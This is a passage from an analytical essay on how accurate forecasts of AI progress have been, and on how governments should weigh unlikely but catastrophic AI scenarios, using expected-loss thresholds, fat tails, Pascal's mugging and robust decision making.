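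The tournament also doesn't show whose long-run risk estimates to trust, because participants who were more accurate on the short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. A later question, whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, may be more informative about AGI. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

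### The panel that came afterwards

Participants in 2022 made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so some of their surprise is understandable. The Institute's later project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, is a harder test because it has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025, when rapid progress was already common knowledge. The panelists take some care with their answers, with experts spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

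In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is less dramatic than it sounds, because that version of the test had only 15 problems, each worth almost seven percentage points, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A commenter on the post adds that earlier AI systems had solved three between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

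Panelists also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of the amount that panelists expected by the end of the year.

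The biggest miss was in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar prize each, only around 2054. The median expert on the Institute's panel was much more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. In September 2026 an OpenAI system produced a proof that appears to solve one of them, though Todd warns that formal validation could take years. In November a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Williams reports that others have independently verified the proof.

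The event's early arrival doesn't by itself make the panel's 60% wrong. But if the chance were the same each year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply only about 7% by September 2026. Todd, a panel member who expected faster progress than most, had given 7% for December 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the event. Marcus called that forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd thinks his numbers were too low because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. Averaging the two was reasonable given the uncertainty, and it would have worked well if progress had slowed. Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most others expected no large effects on output or employment by now, and none have appeared.

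The panel's AGI dates are still much later than those of *AI 2027*. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available AI system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

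People often quote 2050 without the condition attached to it. If the panel's medians were one person's forecast, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 40% (half of 80%) and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. The same forecast gives a 20% chance by 2039, so even a panel with late median dates does not treat AGI in the 2030s as a remote possibility.

Comparing these answers with other surveys takes care, because the question is about what panelists will agree on. People may expect AGI without expecting most experts to admit that it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report after readers, including titotal, objected to its treatment of a similar question, according to the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

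### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI from 2022 to 2026. He has since graded it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), by another member of the online forum where the scenario first appeared, grades every prediction for the first three years.

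| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The published totals for the last two columns are 8 and 6, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.) More than half of the 35 predictions were right, and a fifth were wrong. Accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead, from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect from a forecaster with real but limited foresight.

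On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027* and so isn't a neutral judge, listed some of Kokotajlo's mistakes. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China to start in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not come. He predicted two of these three developments too late, which is evidence against the view that he always predicts change too early.

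It is harder to say how impressive the total is, because Kokotajlo gave no probabilities and the graders had no other forecast from 2021 to compare with his. The table doesn't show whether his nineteen correct predictions reflect great skill or a list with many easy items.

*AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo, because many people chose to follow him before they knew how it would turn out. Its first grading is again a self-assessment. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate how fast each measurable quantity moved relative to the scenario. In February 2026 they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary new data.

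The average combines very different results. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario predicted that AI systems would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best system reached 74.5%, making less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly above the forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* examines a test of computer use on which the scenario predicted a score of 65% by August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% in late September, and a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% a few days later.

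The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as on a typical run of the original forecasting model with a 2027 date, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the erroneous graph that accompanied the scenario. The overall grade also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean is 75% and the median is 84%. They preferred the method that gave the lower figures and published the spreadsheet, so others can repeat the exercise. But they also wrote the predictions, decided how to measure them and chose how to combine the results.

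At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of in 2027. At 75%, it would happen between roughly August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be somewhat later than this simple adjustment implied, because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

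After METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's AI systems were improving about twice as fast as before, a commentator claimed that research acceleration was now several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Rough arithmetic supports this. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress about twice as fast in late 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. If algorithms account for half of all progress, tripling their pace doubles the total, so METR's estimate for October 2026 would match the scenario's January 2027. But if overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast, the lower figure METR allowed for, algorithmic progress would be only 1.6 times as fast, which is behind the scenario. The match is also loose because METR compared growth in test scores with an earlier period, while the scenario compares research with and without AI. And even if this one quantity is ahead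 of the scenario, the average of all the quantities could be behind it.

### Bold forecasts that failed

Many confident AI forecasts have failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1985 they were nowhere near it. In the late 1950s he and Allen Newell had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about three decades after the deadline. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would beat the champion, but this would not have helped anyone who had planned around their date.

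Recent leaders of the field have made similar mistakes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists eleven prominent predictions, of which five had reached a verdict by September 2026. Four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them.
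- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by 2025.

The website's operators are anonymous and use two AI systems to check their verdicts, so the grades deserve some caution. The verdict on Hinton is based on the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023. That increase makes his advice about training look badly mistaken, but it doesn't directly test his claim about accuracy, because hospitals might want more radiologists even if software read scans more accurately.

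The only hit was the Olympiad gold medal, which the site credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI. He had bet on it with the researcher Paul Christiano. In their published terms, Yudkowsky gave the event a chance of at least 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky's forecast was better by a factor of two, but neither had said the event would happen, so calling it a "hit" overstates what he predicted.

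Todd finds that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In his view, someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have done quite well. This correction suits recent claims about what AI can do. Applied to Simon's twenty-year forecast from 1965, it would allow up to sixty years, or until 2025.

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is another famous forecast that cannot be fully judged yet. It predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its main predictions: three are on track, two are open, two are too early to judge, and one, that open-source AI would fade, is clearly wrong. The scorecard does not yet grade any prediction as right, which would be a stronger grade than on track.

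Forecasts can also lose support without being proven wrong. On Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from about 2031 to about 2033 during 2025. If an event has the same chance of occurring every year, each year without it moves the median date one year later, even if forecasters learn nothing about that chance. On that assumption, about half of the two-year delay came from the passage of time and half from forecasters becoming less optimistic. A median that moves a year later every year would still count against forecasters who had expected the chance to rise steeply, as most people with early AGI dates do.

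### Which forecasts people remember

Suppose a thousand people each publish a bold forecast with a 2% chance of coming true. If their subjects are unrelated, about twenty will be right by luck. Journalists and readers will then focus on those twenty, and almost nobody will count the other 980. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario has this problem, because people went back to it after it had done well, and so does Schmidt's remark about mathematics.

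Selection can also work against sceptics. In a public letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander quotes statements from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which Pinker doubted that AI would become much more capable. The statements look bad now, but an opponent picked them, and anyone who has commented on a subject for years has said something regrettable. AI Forecast Ledger's operators say that they log the "loudest" predictions. Those may be less accurate than average, so the success rate of one in five can't be assumed to apply to bold AI forecasts in general.

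Timing also distorts the record. A forecast that AI will do something by 2030 can be proved right at any time but can't be proved wrong until 2030 is over, while a forecast that AI won't do something before 2050 can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right until 2050. Counting only settled forecasts in 2026 therefore favours bold forecasters whose deadlines lie ahead and makes cautious long-range forecasters look worse than they are. Bold forecasts whose deadlines have passed, such as those for 2025, are a fairer sample.

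The remedy is to set the list of forecasts before the outcomes are known, attach a probability to each, and score them all. The 2022 tournament did this, and individuals can too. In August, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed all ten of its author's predictions for the year, with help from two AI systems, and reported an early failure. The author had bet that no general-purpose AI system would play Pokémon or a similar video game as well as a typical ten-year-old, but by June one apparently did.

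### Scoring a 2% forecast

Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score. For a single question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports a score of 0.081 for superforecasters on one large set of questions about world events. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report 0.101 for the AI system GPT-4.5 in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

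On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast gets a Brier score of (0.023 − 1)², or 0.95, where lower is better. The experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25, far better than either, but that doesn't make 2.3% unreasonable. Suppose two of a hundred unrelated events happen, each with a true probability of 2%. A forecaster who said 2% every time scores 0.96 on each of those two and almost zero on the other 98, for an average of 0.0196. One who said 10% every time scores better on the two events that happened but has a worse average, 0.026.

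The Brier score does little to expose forecasters who make small probabilities too small. If five of the hundred events happen, a forecaster who said 2% for each averages 0.0484, and one who said 5% averages 0.0475. The difference is tiny, although the first forecaster expected only two events. Counting the events is more revealing, because if the true probabilities were 2%, five or more of the hundred would happen only about 5% of the time.

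The tournament's four AI questions can't be counted this way because they were related: faster progress in AI could produce all four outcomes. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four, and the forecasts would look absurd. But suppose a superforecaster in 2022 gave rapid progress a 5% chance, and thought the four outcomes together were 50% likely if it happened and 1% likely if it didn't. That forecaster would have given all four about a 3.5% chance, and they should count as one surprise.

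The same person does have to change their mind afterwards, because by Bayes' rule the four outcomes raise the probability of rapid progress from 5% to 72%. A forecaster could reasonably have been surprised in July 2025, but much less reasonably by December, when the panel's median expert expected AI systems to need five more years to reach a programming score that GPT-5.2 achieved almost immediately.

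## When an unlikely scenario should still affect decisions

A government can be right to prepare for an event even if forecasters are right that it's unlikely. Most homeowners don't expect a fire this year, yet they buy insurance. Whether to prepare for an extreme AI scenario depends not only on how likely it is, but also on how bad the outcome would be, what preparation costs and how much it would help. People who dismiss such a scenario often have good reasons for thinking it won't happen, but they then treat those reasons as settling whether anyone should prepare for it.

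### The probability at which preparation pays

Suppose a scenario has probability p and would cause a loss L. Preparing costs C whether or not the scenario happens, and it averts a share r of the loss if it does. A ministry that does nothing has an expected loss of pL. If it prepares, its expected cost is

C + p(1 − r)L

Preparing is cheaper on average when this is less than pL, which happens when

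p > C / (rL)

If preparing costs £1 billion and would avert a quarter of a £200 billion loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of the loss exceeds 1/(0.25 × 200), or 2%. At a probability of 5%, the expected total cost is £10 billion without preparation and £8.5 billion with it. At 1%, the figures are £2 billion and £2.5 billion, so preparing would cost more than it saves on average.

The threshold depends on the particular measure as much as on the scenario. The table uses invented figures for four measures against the same £200 billion loss.

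| Measure | Cost (£ billion) | Share of loss averted | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing AI systems and training staff | 1 | 25% | 2% |
| The same, if it brings £0.8 billion of other benefits | 0.2 after benefits | 25% | 0.4% |
| Backup systems for essential services | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Strict licensing of AI development | 30 | 50% | 30% |

An official who gives the scenario a 5% chance should pay for the testing but reject the backup systems and the licensing. There is no single answer to whether the government should "take the scenario seriously", because the same probability is high enough to justify one measure and far too low to justify another.

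The formula treats a £200 billion loss as 200 times as bad as a £1 billion one, but most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, which lowers the threshold. The formula also compares preparing now with never preparing, when the ministry may be able to wait. Suppose the probability is 5% and a reliable warning will come later, usually early enough to start the testing programme. If there is a 1% chance that the scenario arrives before the warning, waiting costs about £8.0 billion on average, less than the £8.5 billion for acting now. If that chance is 2.5%, waiting costs more, at £8.8 billion. Waiting for better evidence can therefore be a sound response to an alarming scenario, provided that the evidence is likely to come first.

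In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Price thinks people who want to dismiss a catastrophic risk need a much stronger case than those who raise it, because wrongly dismissing the risk would do far more harm than wrongly raising it. Hospitals similarly accept many false alarms over suspected heart attacks to avoid missing a real one.

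Price's principle follows from the formula, since a larger L lowers the threshold. But the threshold also depends on C and r, which the principle leaves out. The principle is a good guide to which risks to investigate, because an investigation usually costs little, but it can't by itself justify the licensing scheme in the table.

### How far to trust a tiny probability

NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure on the Space Shuttle. Price recalls that engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed after the 1986 *Challenger* disaster put the risk at about 1 in 100. The Shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two crews, so the engineers' estimate was much closer. Someone who had put the managers' figure into the threshold formula would have made the wrong decision even with correct arithmetic.

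Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such small figures need special care. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a million, they have really estimated its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

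Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is right contributes just under one in a million to the total risk. The case where it is wrong contributes 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. The total is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

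A 1% chance of error is a reasonable assumption even for expert work. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The mistake can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

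Before an accelerator opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that it had less than a 2 in a billion chance per year of producing a particle that would destroy the Earth. The calculation had about thirty steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The calculation was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so this is weaker evidence than it seems. Two researchers noticed the flaw only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, which shows that a flawed argument can still reach a correct conclusion.

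*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an even smaller figure from a physicist who had helped write a safety analysis and who, when asked about black holes at Europe's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify a probability that low. The written analysis was more convincing than the number because it combined three arguments, each of which would still help if the one before it failed. In the one-in-a-million example, a second independent argument with its own 1% chance of error would cut the total probability from about 100 in a million to about 2 in a million.

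Doubt about an argument can lower a probability estimate as well as raise it. Critics make this objection, and Ord and colleagues agree in general, but an estimate close to zero can barely fall. The same formula reduces confident predictions of disaster, because a very high estimate can barely rise. If someone argues for a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe, with a 20% chance that the argument is wrong and a 5% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total is 73%.

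The correction is much larger for Marcus's estimate of one in 26 billion, which assumes that eight steps are independent. If there is a 10% chance that this assumption is badly wrong, and the story would then have a 1% probability, its overall probability is about one in a thousand.

The weak point of this reasoning is that P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, is usually a guess. If it is one in a million rather than 1%, the correction becomes negligible. People who use this reasoning to keep a scenario under consideration should therefore explain how the harm could come about. They don't have to be certain that the reasoning is right. In the example where experts put the risk at one in a million, someone who thinks the correction has a 90% chance of being misguided should still put the risk at about one in 90,000, eleven times the experts' figure.

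### Weitzman, Nordhaus and fat tails

So far the loss L has been a single known number. A real scenario, such as people losing control of an advanced AI system, could do a little harm or an enormous amount, with the worst outcomes the least likely. Suppose a loss of 10 has a 10% chance, a loss of 100 a 1% chance, a loss of 1,000 a 0.1% chance, and so on. Each of these adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total keeps growing as larger losses are included. If each tenfold larger loss is instead a hundred times less likely, the losses add 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, and the total settles at about 1.1, with almost all of it coming from the first three terms.

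Statisticians call a tail fat when the probability of larger outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid when people face a new kind of catastrophe. People rarely see extreme outcomes, so they must estimate the spread of outcomes from limited data, and their uncertainty about the spread makes the tail fatter. Weitzman also assumed, as economists commonly do, that each further loss hurts more as people get poorer. Under these assumptions, the harm from larger disasters grows faster than their probability shrinks. The amount society should give up today for one extra unit of future consumption then becomes infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem.

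Weitzman didn't take the infinity literally. Any upper limit on the loss removes it, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows much about. In practice, he objected to analysts who cut off the tail at some small probability and ignore the rest, and he rejected the idea that small, imprecise probabilities should be "set precisely to 0". He very roughly estimated that, unless governments did more than gradually tighten their policies, there was a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming within about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C, so the outcomes analysts were discarding were not especially unlikely. He listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change, though he thought climate change was more critical, a view he called little more than intuition.

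The economist William Nordhaus replied in a discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), that a society with the preferences Weitzman assumed would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of a collision, even one in 10 to the power of a million. No real society behaves like that, which suggests that people treat total ruin as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

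Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail isn't enough to produce the theorem. Let c be consumption. If the probability of very low consumption behaves like cᵏ, and the value of an extra unit behaves like c^−α, where α measures aversion to risk, then the expected value of an extra unit stays finite as long as

α < k + 1

A smaller k means a fatter tail. Nordhaus estimated k at about 3 from economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, so α would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. But for collapses of more than 70%, his estimate fell to 2.4, though it was based on few cases. A record of wars and depressions in individual countries also contains no example of a worldwide collapse or extinction.

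Nordhaus's most useful contribution for AI may be a test of whether the tail matters to a decision. Planners might forbid building within 100 metres of an earthquake fault, based on quakes that happen about once a century. They can repeat the analysis with quakes that happen once in a thousand years, then once in ten thousand. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can leave the rarer quakes out. If it rises to 200 metres and settles there, the rarer quakes matter but the problem has a solution. The planning method fails only if the distance keeps growing without limit. Nordhaus adds that a terrible outcome can be irrelevant to policy when no policy could prevent it. In the threshold formula, r is then zero, so no probability is high enough to justify acting.

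Nordhaus has the stronger argument in the dispute over infinite expected losses, and he found no "loaded gun" in the climate data. But he too warned that tail events are sometimes extremely important and that analysts must take care to include them. A ministry that wants to leave out the worst AI scenarios can use his test to check whether including them would change its plan.

### Pascal's mugging

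If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, anyone can control other people's decisions by inventing one. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for £10 and promises to use magic to save a trillion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying and give him a one in a billion chance of telling the truth. The expected number of lives saved is still a thousand, which makes the £10 seem worth paying. If you lower the probability, he can promise to save more lives.

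People have proposed several limits on this kind of reasoning, and each has a drawback. One is to put an upper bound on how much any outcome can matter, as Nordhaus's asteroid example suggests. That stops the stranger from raising his offer forever, but if the bound is very high, he can still raise it a long way. Another is to assign lower probabilities to larger promises, because a person is much less likely to hold the fate of a trillion people than the fate of ten. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a version of this.

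A simpler rule is to treat every probability below some cut-off as zero. Weitzman thought such cut-offs were arbitrary. They also fail to account for the way small risks add up. If a country faces a thousand independent dangers, each with a one in 10,000 chance of happening, ignoring them all means ignoring a nearly 10% chance that at least one happens.

Ord and colleagues address a related objection, that their reasoning would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. But nobody knows of any way it could, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two possibilities cancel out. A ministry can apply the same test to an AI measure. If there is no more reason to think the measure would prevent the catastrophe than cause it, the size of the catastrophe is no reason to adopt the measure.

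Price concedes that the mugging objection is reasonable but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". He is right about what people claim. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, the median researcher gave extinction or similarly severe disempowerment a 10% chance, and acting on a 10% chance isn't giving in to a mugging. Advocates do come close to mugging when they answer an objection to their 10% figure by saying that even one in a billion would be enough, because they are no longer relying on the evidence that set AI apart from the stranger's magic.

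### When nobody can justify the number

The threshold formula is little help to a ministry that has no reliable estimate of p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments have no such estimate for human extinction from AI. When they reposted the 2024 essay in October 2026, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous, although such estimates were influencing policy more than ever.

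Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right. The first is to count similar cases, as a car insurer does with past accidents, but there are no similar cases for superintelligent AI. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people could build such an AI or would lose control of it. The second is to calculate from an accepted theory. This works for asteroids, because their motion is purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if companies or academics use it, but they think a government must be able to justify its policies to the people who bear the burden. If it restricts the open release of AI systems, for example, some people and companies must give up a real benefit because of a risk that nobody can demonstrate.

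A ministry that accepts this argument and disregards every estimate of extinction probability must still decide whether to fund the testing programme with the 2% threshold. If it refuses because the danger is speculative, it acts as though the probability were below 2%, an assumption with no better foundation than the 10% estimate it rejected. The argument therefore justifies disregarding the estimates, but not dismissing the scenario.

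Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A ministry can apply that advice without settling on one probability. In the AI Impacts survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. If the ministry used 1% and 25% as its range, the testing programme with other benefits, whose threshold is 0.4%, would be worthwhile at both ends. Licensing, whose threshold is 30%, would not be worthwhile at either. The decision would depend on which estimate is right only for the plain testing programme and the backup systems.

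Their argument is therefore strongest against expensive measures that are justified only when the probability is high. They also say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. If so, r is negative, and the restrictions are unjustified at any probability. But this prediction needs as much support as the ones they criticise.

A product manager at Metaculus defends stating probabilities in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* because they let others track who predicts AI progress accurately, and because policymakers can use them alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. Tracking accuracy works well for milestones that arrive within a few years. It works less well for extinction, because forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with their estimates of long-run danger.

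### Plans that work in many futures

Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the research organisation RAND developed an approach for cases like this, called robust decision making. Analysts test several plans in a large number of possible futures, often thousands of computer simulations, instead of first agreeing on probabilities and then looking for the plan with the best average result. They look for the conditions under which a plan fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

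One way to compare the plans is by regret, which is a plan's cost in a given future minus the cost of the best plan for that future. The next table shows total costs in billions of pounds, with regret in brackets. These figures are also invented.

| Plan | Slow AI progress | Steady progress | Fast progress | Very fast progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 (0) | 40 (15) | 200 (70) | 1,000 (470) |
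| Testing and trained staff | 1 (1) | 25 (0) | 151 (21) | 751 (221) |
| Strict licensing | 30 (30) | 50 (25) | 130 (0) | 530 (0) |

Without the very fast future in the last column, testing looks like the most robust plan, because its largest regret is 21, compared with 30 for licensing and 70 for doing nothing. Including that future raises testing's largest regret to 221, and licensing then looks best. A ministry that always chose the plan with the smallest maximum regret would therefore let whoever proposed the most extreme scenario make the decision, which is what critics of extreme scenarios fear.

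In robust decision making, analysts who find that testing does badly when progress is very fast work out how likely that future would have to be before another plan became preferable. If the only possibilities were slow and very fast progress, licensing would have the lower average cost once the probability of very fast progress reached about 12%. The ministry can then debate whether 12% is believable, which is easier than agreeing on an exact probability. It can also look for a better plan, such as starting the tests and drafting a licensing law now, but passing the law only if the tests show that progress is speeding up.

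In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts, including forecasts of AGI within a few years, the way defence planners treat a possible conflict over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11. Planners prepare for such contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They choose ones that are plausible, would have serious consequences and are not adequately prepared for.

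The report also describes the harms of overreacting. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones, and badly designed rules can favour large companies or block useful research, a loss nobody can measure. An appeal to catastrophe can justify almost any spending on precautions. Sarma and colleagues therefore prioritise investments that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government experts who can evaluate AI systems. They want security policies to assume the shorter plausible timelines, because dangerous capabilities matter as soon as they exist. Governments can wait for measurable effects on jobs before helping workers, but they need to build the means of delivering that help beforehand.

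The report suggests signs that plans need revising, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. It also warns against relying on automatic tripwires, since AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy. If the shortest timelines are right, many of the recommended preparations would come too late.

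Language models did most of the drafting of this report, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Kokotajlo and Narayanan were both among those who gave feedback. The report's agreement with existing writing is weak confirmation of its advice, as with the surveyed language models' 10% for extinction, so the advice has to be judged on the reasons given for it. The comparison with defence is helpful but incomplete, because planners know where Taiwan is and roughly what forces each side has, but much less about what an AGI could do. This makes it harder to tell whether a given preparation for AGI would work.

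### Whether doing nothing is the safe choice

In a critique of AI 2027's forecasting model, titotal objects to people basing life decisions on such work, and advises finding plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty" about AI and avoiding actions that would go badly wrong if the forecast proved mistaken.

The usual reply is that doing nothing also relies on a forecast. A student who stays on a conventional career path, or a ministry that keeps its current budget, is assuming, generally without saying so, that AI will change little for a long time. If AI progresses quickly, they may lose more by not preparing than they would have lost by preparing unnecessarily. Extreme uncertainty also includes a reasonable chance of AGI within most people's lifetimes, so doing nothing is hard to defend as the robust choice.

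This reply is right that inaction needs the same scrutiny as action, but that doesn't make the two equally risky. Someone who takes a job in AI safety for two years can usually go back to other work, but someone who spends their retirement savings because they expect the world to end in 2027 can't get the money back. titotal's warning applies fully to the second person and only weakly to the first, even if they believe the same forecast.

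There may also be no plan that works well in every future. Suppose a campaign for new AI laws can prepare for early AGI, late AGI, or a compromise between them. Preparing for one timeline would achieve 10 units of good if that timeline is right and nothing if it is wrong, while the compromise would achieve 4 units either way. If both timelines are equally likely, choosing one gives an average of 5, so the compromise gives up 1 unit on average in exchange for certainty. If one timeline has an 80% chance, preparing for it gives an average of 8, twice what the compromise achieves. A campaigner who refuses to consider probabilities at all can't tell which case applies.

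## Accepted grounds for setting a worst case aside

Governments can't prepare for every disaster someone can describe, so planners have to leave some scenarios out. They usually give one of four reasons: the scenario needs something that is no longer available, it contradicts what people have observed, tests show that a capability it depends on is absent, or it falls outside the period or purpose of the decision. How extreme the scenario looks isn't one of these reasons. All four can be good reasons, but people often use them to dismiss scenarios they don't cover.

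### The coal in RCP8.5

The best-known worst case in climate research is Representative Concentration Pathway 8.5 (RCP8.5), an emissions scenario from 2011. The number refers to extra heating of 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. In the scenario, the world reaches that level because carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple and coal use increases fivefold, with industry turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short.

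Hausfather, Peters and Forster write in *On the death of RCP8.5* that these assumptions looked less strange at the time, when emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. RCP8.5 was still always a worst case. The researchers took it from around the 90th percentile of the available baseline scenarios, which assume no further effort to limit climate change. But many people later called it "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated badly.

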